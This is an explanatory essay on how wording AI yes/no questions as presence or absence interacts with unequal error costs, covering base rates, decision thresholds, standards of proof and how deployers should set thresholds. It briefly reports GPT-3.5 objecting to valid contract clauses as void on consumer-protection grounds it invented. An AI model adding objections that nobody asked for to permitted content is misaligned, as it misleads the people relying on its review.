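# Presence and absence framing and unequal error costs in AI yes/no judgments

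## What a yes or no answer says and the two ways it can be wrong

Many questions people ask artificial intelligence systems have only two answers. A hospital asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, a law firm whether a consumer contract contains a void clause, and a bank whether a card payment is fraudulent. Each question can be reversed to ask whether the X-ray is free of fractures, every clause is valid, or the payment is legitimate. The answer to one version logically settles the other, but language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, which read and write text) can give inconsistent answers to the two. This matters because the two possible mistakes rarely do equal harm. Sending home someone with a broken hip usually does more harm than ordering a second scan for someone without one.

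A confirm question asks whether something is present, as in "Is there a fracture?" An exclude question asks whether something is absent or can be ruled out, as in "Is this X-ray free of fractures?" Two questions form a mirrored pair if they are exact opposites, so that a yes to one means a no to the other. Polarity is the positive or negative wording of a question or answer option.

An exclude question is not always the opposite of the obvious confirm question. Suppose a patient has a one in five chance of having cancer. The right answer to "Is cancer present?" is "probably not", and the right answer to "Can the doctor rule cancer out?" is "no". These answers are consistent because ruling cancer out takes more than showing that it is unlikely. How much more depends on the burden of proof. Anyone who tests a model with this pair and expects opposite answers will wrongly record an inconsistency.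 The opposite of the second question is "Does cancer remain a real possibility?"

Answers to questions that seem to be only about presence can also contain exclusions. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 language models 102 commercial contracts and asked about 41 types of clause, for example whether one party grants the other a licence. The models had to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". That reply is a claim about the whole contract, and the longest contract was about 300,000 characters.

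### Naming the errors by what is true

Statisticians call the two mistakes false positives and false negatives, but these names depend on which answer counts as positive. If the question changes from "Is the hip broken?" to "Is the hip intact?", the labels swap even though the patient's condition is the same. It is safer to name the errors by the state of the world. A false reassurance leaves a real danger unaddressed, while a false alarm reports a danger that does not exist.

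| Question | What is true | Wrong answer | Label if "yes" counts as positive | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a fracture?" | Fracture | No | False negative | False reassurance |
| "Is the X-ray free of fractures?" | Fracture | Yes | False positive | False reassurance |
| "Is there a fracture?" | No fracture | Yes | False positive | False alarm |
| "Is the X-ray free of fractures?" | No fracture | No | False negative | False alarm |
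| "Is the alarm connected?" | Not connected | Yes | False positive | False reassurance |
| "Is the alarm connected?" | Connected | No | False negative | False alarm |

When a question asks whether a safeguard is present, such as an alarm, a working backup or a valid insurance policy, the falsely reassuring error is a wrong "yes". If a team tunes its system to "minimize false negatives" across a checklist that mixes hazards and safeguards, the system will miss fewer hazards but wrongly confirm more safeguards.

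Whether a wrong answer is a false reassurance or a false alarm can also depend on who is asking. Suppose a contract contains a licence and the model replies "no related clause". For a company buying the firm that granted the licence, this is a false reassurance, because someone else holds rights over what it is about to buy. The same answer is a false alarm for the licensee checking that its rights are in writing.

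A model can easily eliminate one kind of error if it ignores the other. For example, a model that always returns some text will never wrongly say that there is nothing to find. Liu and colleagues measured how often each model replied "no related clause" when the contract did contain one. The rate was 31% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, about 7% for GPT-4.1 and zero for Google's small Gemma 3 4B. But Gemma's F1 score, which combines finding the right clauses with not returning wrong ones, was only 0.188, against 0.641 for GPT-4.1. The models date from mid-2025, so the figures illustrate the point but are a poor guide to current systems.

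False alarms also do harm, often to people who don't run the system. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for review. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two-thirds of the claims the algorithm flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group behind the story, put the money wasted on these checks at about £4.4 million in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). That figure excludes the burden on claimants. Where a flag alone is enough to stop someone's rent money, the false alarm may well be the worse of the two errors.

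### How far to trust a "yes" and a "no"

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A patient wants to know how likely their result is to be right, which depends on both of these and on the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing asked about is present.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 50 of them have the disease. The test catches 45 of the 50 and misses 5. Of the 950 healthy people, it clears 855 and falsely flags 95. So 140 people get a "yes", which is right for 45 of them, or 32%. The other 860 get a "no", which is right for 855 of them, or 99.4%.

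In a specialist clinic where 400 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same test catches 360 of them and misses 40. It clears 540 healthy patients and falsely flags 60. A "yes" is now right 86% of the time (360 of 420) and a "no" 93% of the time (540 of 580). The test itself hasn't changed, but a clinician who learned to trust its "no" in the first group would trust it here too, where it is wrong twelve times as often.

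The 99.4% also makes the test look a little better than it is, because 95% of the first group were healthy to begin with. A "no" lowered a person's risk of being sick from 5% to about 0.6%, which is useful but a much smaller change than the 99.4% suggests. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. It is 90% in both groups, but a program that answered "no" to everybody would score 95% in the first group while missing all 50 sick people. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious.

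The same is true of real tests. In *Statistics Notes*, Altman and Bland (1994) discussed a study of liver scans in which 75% of the patients had an abnormal liver. Of the 263 patients with abnormal scans, 231 (88%) did have an abnormal liver. Altman and Bland calculated that if only 25% of patients had the abnormality, an abnormal scan would be right 45% of the time and a normal scan 95% of the time.

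This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the test is used in a new setting. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges that features of the population can change them. This matters for AI systems because a hospital that mostly sees advanced disease gives a model easier cases than a family doctor does, so the sensitivity measured at the hospital may not hold in the family doctor's practice.

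The base rate is one possible reason why the DWP algorithm did worse after its pilot. Big Brother Watch reported that two of every three cases flagged as high-risk in the pilot involved a wrong payment. Later, roughly one in three did. If wrong payments were more common in the pilot group, the share of correct flags would have fallen afterward even if the algorithm hadn't changed. The share would also have fallen if the algorithm had become worse, so we can't tell from that figure alone which explanation is right.

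Someone choosing a legal model from its benchmark scores faces the same problem. In the test set that Liu and colleagues used, 30% of the questions have a matching clause. In *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, 11% of the liability clauses are void. A reviewer with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right in 79% of its flags at the first rate and in 53% at the second. (The early model GPT-3.5 added a further difficulty in the German collection, since it was prone to flagging valid clauses as void. It objected, on consumer protection grounds, to a clause that applied only to merchants.)

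### Probabilities and the trade-off curve

Many systems can give a probability as well as a yes or no. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, if a model is well calibrated, one in five of the patients it puts at 20% should turn out to have the disease. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well a model ranks sicker patients above healthier ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the ranking of the patients would not change, but a woman at extreme risk would seem to need no major surgery. Flores and colleagues mention the opposite failure, a forecast that gives every case the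 base rate, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding about anyone in particular.

To turn a probability into a yes or no, someone has to pick a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. Each cut-off gives a pair of error rates, called the system's operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins all the available operating points, plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

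The test above, with 90% for both rates, is one point on such a curve. The table below compares it with two invented points nearby, for the group in which 50 of 1,000 people are ill. The last two columns count each false alarm as one unit of cost and each missed case as 10 or 100 units.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | Falsely flagged | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
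|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 98% | 20 | 19 | 219 | 2,019 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 5 | 95 | 145 | 595 |
| Low | 98% | 70% | 1 | 285 | 295 | 385 |

All three rows describe the same model, and we can't say how good it is without deciding how many units of loss a miss counts for. If a miss counts for 10 units, the middle cut-off gives the lowest total loss, but at 100 units the low cut-off does. The best cut-off also depends on the base rate. With 400 ill people and a miss counted as 10 units, the total loss is 460 units at the middle cut-off and 260 at the low one.

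### From a probability to an action

There is a way to find the right cut-off without trying them all. Let $p$ be the probability of danger given the evidence, $A$ the cost of a false alarm and $R$ the cost of a false reassurance. Someone who acts (refers the patient, blocks the payment) is wrong with probability $1-p$, so acting costs $(1-p)A$ on average. Someone who does not act is wrong with probability $p$, which costs $pR$ on average. The two are equal when

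$$(1-p)A = pR, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p^{*} = \frac{A}{A+R}.$$

Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability is above the threshold $p^{*}$. The threshold is $1/(1+k)$, so it depends only on the cost ratio $k = R/A$, the cost of a false reassurance divided by the cost of a false alarm. It is one half when the two costs are equal, 1/11 (about 9%) when a false reassurance is ten times as costly, and 10/11 when a false alarm is ten times as costly.

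Medicine and machine learning each have a standard source for this way of thinking. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) applied it to clinical decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Elkan (2001) applied it to classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it can be best to act as if one answer is true even when the other is more probable.

If a patient has a 20% risk of cancer, and missing a cancer is 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units without a referral and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units with one. The doctor should therefore refer the patient, but should also tell them that cancer is probably not present. A system that can answer only yes or no can convey only one of these two things.

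Health services already act on probabilities far below 50%. *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), sets the threshold for urgent referral at a 3% risk that cancer explains the symptoms, with some exceptions, including a lower threshold for children. NICE chose 3% after weighing earlier diagnosis against the financial and clinical costs of referring more people. By the formula, a 3% threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of about 32. When the policy is working as intended, 97 of every 100 people referred at that threshold do not have cancer.

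Working backwards from a threshold to the cost ratio it implies is a useful check on anyone's stated preferences, but the ratio is easy to miscalculate. A threshold of 10% implies a cost ratio of 9, not 10, because one true case comes with nine false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues give this reading for ADNEX, where surgeons often use a 10% threshold for advanced surgery. When clinicians from different countries discussed the threshold, the values they found acceptable ranged from 5% to 40%, or from 19 false alarms per cancer down to 1.5. These experts were considering the same operation, so a more accurate model would not settle their disagreement.

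The costs $A$ and $R$ each measure how much worse the wrong action is than the right one would have been in the same case. In Elkan's card payment example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a $1,000 payment, a false alarm therefore costs $40 (the annoyance and the lost fee) and a false reassurance costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes 3.8%. For a $100 payment the threshold is 15.5%, so a single cut-off for all payments would be wrong for most of them.

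Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, and finds this mistake in a widely used set of German loan data. Its cost table assigns 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer (the forgone profit) and 0 to a correct decision. If a bank lends to one good customer and one defaulter, and refuses one of each, it earns 1 and loses 5, ending 4 down. A bank that lends to four good customers ends 4 up. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6. The threshold for refusing a loan is a one in six chance of default under either accounting, because both give the same difference between lending and refusing for each type of customer. But the table's totals are still wrong, which matters because people use totals to compare systems.

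Finding out more is often a third option, besides acting and not acting. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this choice. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without further tests, and in between the test is worth doing. The example test has 90% for both rates, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine and a negative one divides them by nine. At a cost ratio of 10, a patient whose probability of disease is below about 1.1% would stay under the treatment threshold even after a positive result, and one above about 47% would stay over it even after a negative result. Outside that range the result would not change the decision. If the test costs money or hurts, the range narrows from both ends. The patient at 20% is well inside it, so a sensible referral would usually lead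 to another test before any treatment. For an AI system, the middle option might be to request a missing document or hand the case to a person.

### Belief, decision and answer word

A "no" to "Does this patient have cancer?" can express a belief (cancer is less likely than not) or a decision (do not refer). The model may also tend to favor one word over the other, whatever it believes or decides. Suppose a hospital's booking software refers every patient for whom a model answers "yes". The model correctly judges that a patient with a 20% chance of cancer probably doesn't have it, and answers "no". The patient is sent home without a referral, even though a 20% risk is high enough to justify one. The model's answer was accurate as a statement of belief, but the software wrongly treated it as a decision not to refer.

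In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish belief from decision in emergency triage. Two clinicians may agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things, because they weigh a missed emergency and a wasted hospital visit differently. The paper re-examines an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. Poor medical inference could produce these results, but so could sound inference with a strong reluctance to send people to hospital, and the yes/no answers alone are not enough to tell which is responsible. The cause matters because poor inference calls for a better model, whereas reluctance to refer calls for a different threshold.

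Stating the costs of errors should change a model's decision but not its probability estimate. Telling a model that a missed fracture would be a disaster gives it no new information about whether the bone is broken. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates two faults. A model may change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it may keep its probability and choose an action that does not follow from it. In one example, a model must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is again a 1/11 probability of dropping out. Without the first cost, the threshold can't be calculated, however good the estimate, and the model should give a probability and say what is missing.

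The answer word itself can also cause errors, regardless of the subject being judged. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, observes that an ordinary yes/no question combines the verdict, the word "yes" or "no" and the position of that option on the page in a single token, the unit of text that a model produces. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers to the two halves of a mirrored pair. If it says "yes" to both, we can't tell from that pair alone whether the cause was the word, its position or a tendency to affirm. Answer-word bias is a pull toward the word "yes" or "no" whatever it means in the question, like the lean toward "no" in Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Verdict attachment is a preference for the affirmative or negative verdict that remains after word, label and position are balanced.

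The kind of harm answer-word bias causes depends on how the question is worded. A model biased toward "no" will tend to give false reassurance when asked "Is there a fracture?" and false alarms when asked "Is the X-ray free of fractures?" A hospital that switches from one form to the other may believe it has changed how cautious the model is, when it has only changed which error the bias makes more likely.

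Answers to negated questions can be ambiguous, even from careful speakers. In English, someone who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) found in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* that a language model can also switch between "yes" and "no" while its judgment stays the same, so software that records only the first word may store the opposite of the sentence that follows. They advise reading the whole sentence, or offering a choice between fully written-out statements with the wording and order balanced. For an exclude question, it also helps to keep the negation out of the verb. "Is the X-ray free of fractures?" is much harder to misread than "Isn't there a fracture?"

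A usable record for the patient with a 20% chance of cancer would include the probability, the action and a full sentence: "20%; refer; cancer is probably not present, but the risk is above the referral threshold."

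## Deciding whether "present" or "absent" needs the stronger proof

A model should give the same estimate whether someone asks if a condition is present or if it is absent. If it gives a patient a 20% chance of a heart attack, the estimate should still be 20% when the doctor asks about absence instead. But how sure anyone needs to be before answering "present" or "absent" depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, so either answer can need stronger proof.

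### Why "confirmed" and "ruled out" can both get a "no"

Doctors work with two standards, one for ruling a disease in and one for ruling it out. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) measured both in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*. They showed 200 American and Swiss clinicians patient descriptions, varied the probability of disease at random, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a similar emergency), the American clinicians generally ruled the disease out below a probability of 3.8%, ruled it in above 76%, and wanted tests in between. Pauker and Kassirer had derived thresholds of this kind from costs and test accuracy in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, whereas Ebell and colleagues inferred theirs from doctors' choices.

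A patient at 20% falls in the middle zone, so the condition is neither confirmed nor ruled out:

| Question | "Yes" if the risk is | At 2% | At 20% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it confirmed? | 76% or more | No | No | Yes |
| Is it still unconfirmed? | below 76% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it ruled out? | below 3.8% | Yes | No | No |
| Is it still a real possibility? | 3.8% or more | No | Yes | Yes |

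The top two questions have opposite answers at every level of risk, and so do the bottom two. A model may answer "no" to both "Is it confirmed?" and "Is it ruled out?", but it should never answer "yes" to both. A tester can apply this rule without knowing the model's exact thresholds.

The thresholds do matter for judging a single answer. For influenza, the American cut-offs were 4.5% and 55%, and the Swiss cut-offs were 32% and 68%. At a 20% risk of flu, a typical American doctor would therefore order a test, while a typical Swiss doctor would rule flu out. They disagree about what "ruled out" requires. Ebell and colleagues think this may reflect differences between the two healthcare systems. A model asked "Can flu be ruled out?" can't give an answer that is right for both countries unless someone tells it which standard to use.

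### When "present" needs the stronger proof

Criminal trials are the best-known example. The prosecution has to prove guilt, and the defendant doesn't have to prove innocence. The choice of standard decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge believed that a 12-year-old had probably stolen $112 from a pocketbook, but admitted to not being convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. New York law still allowed the judge to find the boy delinquent. The Supreme Court reversed that finding because a child who could lose his liberty for up to six years was entitled to the criminal standard.

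Justice John Harlan, who agreed with the result, explained why standards of proof differ. A court can only judge what probably happened, and it will sometimes be wrong. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones, so the standard should reflect how bad each error is. When two private parties dispute a sum of money, a mistake in favor of one is generally no worse than a mistake in favor of the other, so the court requires only that the claim be more probable than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require stronger proof because, in Harlan's view, convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

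A "not guilty" verdict is thus a "no" to the question "Is guilt confirmed?" A jury can return that verdict even if it thinks the defendant probably committed the crime.

Courts also use a middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, noted that they often apply it to allegations of fraud, where the accused could lose a reputation as well as money. The case concerned how much proof Texas needed to confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Burger found the civil standard too weak for such a loss of liberty, but he also rejected the criminal one. Releasing someone who is seriously ill harms that same person, so it is not clearly the safer mistake. Doctors and relatives would have further chances to correct a wrongful commitment. And psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond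 a reasonable doubt.

That last reason applies directly to AI. If the evidence can never meet a standard, every case gets the same answer. If a hospital tells a model to rule out cancer only when it is certain, the model should never rule it out, and its answers will be useless for deciding whom to send home.

### Ten guilty people and the 91% threshold

The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts endorse ratios like this one but refuse to define "reasonable doubt", which lets jurors who understand the phrase differently reach opposite verdicts on the same facts.

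In *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), John Kaplan argued that a jury should convict only if the expected harm of acquitting is greater than the expected harm of convicting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of class notes on the article, contrasts this with the view that a jury's aim is simply to find the truth. Kaplan's rule is the threshold formula applied to guilt instead of danger. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

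*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that Blackstone's ratio is about how many errors of each kind occur, while the formula is about how bad each one is. Many writers have mistakenly read Blackstone's maxim as a 91% threshold. That threshold can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty.

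Two courts can use the same threshold for conviction and still produce very different ratios of errors. Say each court tries 1,000 people, estimates every defendant's probability of guilt correctly, and convicts when that probability is above 91%. In the first court, 900 defendants are 95% likely to be guilty and 100 are 10% likely, so it convicts 45 innocent people and frees 10 guilty ones. In the second, 500 defendants are 99% likely to be guilty and 500 are 80% likely, so it convicts 5 innocent people and frees 400 guilty ones. DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors.

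People can easily make the same mistake when specifying an AI system. "We would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed case" can mean that a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, or that the finished system should produce ten false alarms per miss. In the earlier example with 50 ill people in 1,000, the middle cut-off did the least total harm of the three when a miss counted as ten times as harmful as a false alarm. It produced 95 false alarms and 5 misses, or 19 false alarms per miss, so a team that insisted on ten per miss would have rejected it.

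Sometimes no amount of evidence is enough to justify acting. DeKay notes that if the penalty is too severe even for the guilty, acquitting is better however strong the evidence. Similarly, a bank whose only response to a suspicious $20 payment is to close the customer's account needs a milder response more than better proof.

Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, objects instead that people change their behavior in response to the standard. A lower standard deters more wrongdoing, but it also discourages harmless acts that might look suspicious. Kaplow argues that the best standard depends on this trade-off, and that the factors behind it have almost nothing to do with those behind the traditional rules. For example, if a government agency flags benefit claims on thin evidence, it may deter fraud but also discourage people from claiming money they are owed. A count of errors among the claims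 it receives would show neither effect. The objection matters much less for X-rays, because a hospital's threshold doesn't affect how many people break bones.

*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) rejects the general use of mathematical methods in trials, even if they made verdicts more accurate, because they would conflict too much with other important values. A standard puzzle in evidence law shows why someone might think so. Suppose 501 of the 1,000 people at a concert sneaked in without paying. A person picked at random probably didn't pay, but no judge would award damages against them on that basis. The same objection applies to a fraud model that flags people mainly because of the base rate in their neighborhood, even if its probabilities are well calibrated.

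Questions with several parts are also difficult for a fixed threshold. If a claimant must prove two independent facts and each is 70% likely, each passes the civil standard of more than 50%, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, would avoid this by replacing the threshold with a ratio that compares the probabilities of competing stories. The claimant's story, at 49%, is more likely than any one of its rivals: that only the first fact is true (21%), that only the second is (21%), or that neither is (9%).

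When a model works through a checklist, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of items, and this problem is worse for exclusions. Suppose a safety report rules out 20 independent hazards, and each still has a 1% chance of being present. The chance that at least one is present is about 18%. The team has to decide whether its standard of proof applies to each hazard or to the report's overall conclusion of "no hazards".

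### When "absent" needs the stronger proof

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) discusses the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would want to be very sure of this, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Both are claims of absence, so the difference in standards comes only from the consequences of being wrong.

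Statistical practice puts the burden of proof on presence by default. Researchers start from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment or chemical has no effect, and reject it only when the data would be surprising if it were true. At the common 5% significance level, a chemical with no effect will still appear to have one in about one test in twenty.

In toxicology, this default favors industry. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that false positives tend to cause too much regulation, which costs companies money, while false negatives tend to cause too little, which harms public health. A stricter significance level reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Larger studies would reduce both, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s.

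Failing to find an effect is also weak evidence that there is none. Douglas discusses a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, with 50 female rats at each dose. The lowest dose caused no significant increase in tumours, which some scientists took as a sign that small doses are safe. But if that dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would be too small to show it. Even if rats never developed tumours on their own, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 had one.

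Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, assumes the true effect is at least that large, and claims "no important effect" only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. If none of 50 rats developed a tumour, the researcher could exclude a tumour rate above about 6% at the 5% level. Excluding a 1% rate would take about 300 rats if none developed a tumour, and many more if some rats get tumours anyway.

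The precautionary principle is a similar approach in public policy. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions of the principle require whoever introduces a product to show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. If a government bans a pesticide, farmers may switch to a worse one, so a rule against any action not proven safe would forbid both the pesticide and the ban. Similarly, a model that never rules out cancer leads to biopsies for healthy people, which can injure them.

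Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, criticizes minimax, a mathematical form of extreme caution. Under minimax, people work out the worst expected loss for each option and choose the option where that loss is smallest, regardless of how likely the worst case is.

If a miss counts as 10 units and a false alarm as 1, the expected loss for an ill patient is 4 units at the high cut-off in the earlier table, 1 at the middle and 0.2 at the low. For a healthy patient, it is 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3. The worst-case losses are therefore 4, 1 and 0.3, so the low cut-off is the minimax choice. If 50 people in 1,000 are ill, its total expected loss is 295 units, about twice that of the middle cut-off. If 400 are ill, its total is the lowest of the three.

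Jeffrey objected that minimax treats nature as an opponent that knows what we dislike. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said we lack an account of when. For an AI system, maximum caution is probably most justified in a new setting where nobody knows the base rate and one of the errors is irreversible.

### When finding nothing is evidence of absence

A failed search is good evidence of absence if it would very likely have succeeded had the thing been there. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Kaplow (2024) describes it as the strength of information in favor of one hypothesis over another, and notes that it is much more familiar in medicine than in law. For a search that finds nothing, the ratio compares how often that happens when the thing is present with how often it happens when the thing is absent:

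$$\text{odds of presence afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 50 are ill. If a search has 90% specificity, the remaining risk depends on how many of those 50 it misses.

| Sensitivity | Ill people missed | People told "nothing found" | Risk among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 35 | 890 | 3.9% |
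| 10% | 45 | 900 | 5.0% |

If a test has 30% sensitivity, finding nothing lowers the risk of illness only from 5% to 3.9%. At 10% sensitivity, the test flags ill and healthy people equally often, so finding nothing leaves the risk at 5%.

The higher a patient's initial risk, the more sensitive a search must be to rule out a disease. Suppose a hospital counts a disease as ruled out when the risk is below 1%. At 90% specificity, a single negative search is enough for a patient who starts at 5% risk if sensitivity is above about 83%. For a patient who starts at 20%, sensitivity must be above about 96%.

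The sensitivity that matters is that of the whole search, including any material the model never received. Suppose a model finds 95% of the relevant clauses in the pages it receives, but a fifth of the contract is missing from the file. If a relevant clause is equally likely to be on any page, the sensitivity for the whole contract is only 76%.

Running the same model again may not help much, because ten runs of one model on one scan are not independent. If the model misses a fracture on the first run, it will probably miss it on the tenth. Ten independent searches with 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity that all found nothing would lower the risk from 5% to 0.4%, but ten runs of one model would probably lower it by much less. A different kind of evidence, such as a second scan from another angle, usually helps more.

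### Whether the one who reports should weigh the costs

So far, the consequences of error have determined how much proof an answer needs. It is less clear who should weigh those consequences, and philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

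Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people act on that probability. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and has to say whether the whole batch is free of live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so neither "accepted" nor "rejected" serves both. Using the strictest standard for everybody would not solve this, because it would be too strict for the veterinarian.

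Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that scientists who state that a probability is 90% are accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%, so they must again decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that the objection was weighty. He also admitted that his account looks little like real science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached.

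Douglas shows that the consequences of error matter before anyone has a probability to report. In the dioxin study, pathologists had to decide which rat livers had tumours. Three reviews of the same slides, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, reached different counts. For the 1990 review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists resorted to majority votes. Dioxin looks safer if a pathologist calls every borderline slide healthy, and more dangerous if the pathologist calls them all cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 review. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because the two higher doses caused other liver damage visible on the slides.

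The labels used to train medical AI reflect a choice about how to classify borderline cases. Suppose 100 X-rays include 20 clear fractures, 20 borderline cases and 60 clearly healthy bones. If the labelers call every borderline case healthy, a model trained on their labels should predict an average fracture risk of 20%. If they call them all fractures, the average should be 40%. Each model could be perfectly calibrated against its own labels. A user who treats either figure as neutral would unknowingly adopt the labelers' view of borderline cases.

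I find Jeffrey's division of labor the better default for AI all the same, provided the user can see how the labels were made.

A cautious user and a bold one can then both use the same 20% estimate without guessing how serious the developer considered a miss. This works when the user understands the number, knows how much harm each kind of error would do, and has time to decide.

Giving users a probability and letting them set the threshold fails when no person makes the decision. If booking software refers patients on a "yes", someone has to set the threshold in advance. The approach also fails at scale, because when a model screens 10,000 contracts and a lawyer reads only the ones it flags, the model has in effect decided all the others. A frightened patient who asks at midnight whether to go to hospital needs advice as well as a percentage. Some users should not set the threshold alone,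 because other people bear the errors. For example, a false alarm may have little effect on a benefits office but leave a claimant unable to pay the rent.

The form of the answer can also force someone to set a threshold. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by considering the form in which they must report results. An AI system that has to choose between "low", "medium" and "high" risk raises a similar problem, because someone must decide where "low" ends. In all these cases, the organization that deploys the system should choose the threshold, publish it, and show the probability next to the answer. This is compatible with Jeffrey's view, since he allowed that a scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use.

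### A procedure for setting the standard

Suppose a company is buying a supplier and asks a model whether each of the supplier's contracts lets the customer cancel if the supplier changes owners. The buyer could set the standard of proof as follows.

1. Name who bears each error. If the model misses a clause, the buyer may lose a customer. If it reports a clause that isn't there, the buyer pays a lawyer to check. Here both errors fall on the buyer. Where they fall on different people, those people or someone who represents them should have a say in the next step.

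2. Set the cost ratio. If a missed clause costs $40,000 on average and a lawyer's check costs $400, the ratio is 100 and the threshold for sending a contract to the lawyer is about 1%. If people disagree about the costs, try the lowest and highest ratios that anyone defends and see whether the decision changes.

3. Choose the default answer, which the system gives when the evidence meets neither standard or a file won't open. For this buyer it should be "send to a lawyer". For an accusation of fraud it should usually be "not proved". Then check that the evidence can meet the standard at least some of the time. If it can't, the default will be the answer in every case.

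4. Word the "no" to match the evidence. If 5% of such contracts contain the clause and the model's specificity is 90%, the risks are the same as in the disease example. With 90% sensitivity, the system can report the clause as ruled out. With 30%, it can report only that it did not find one.

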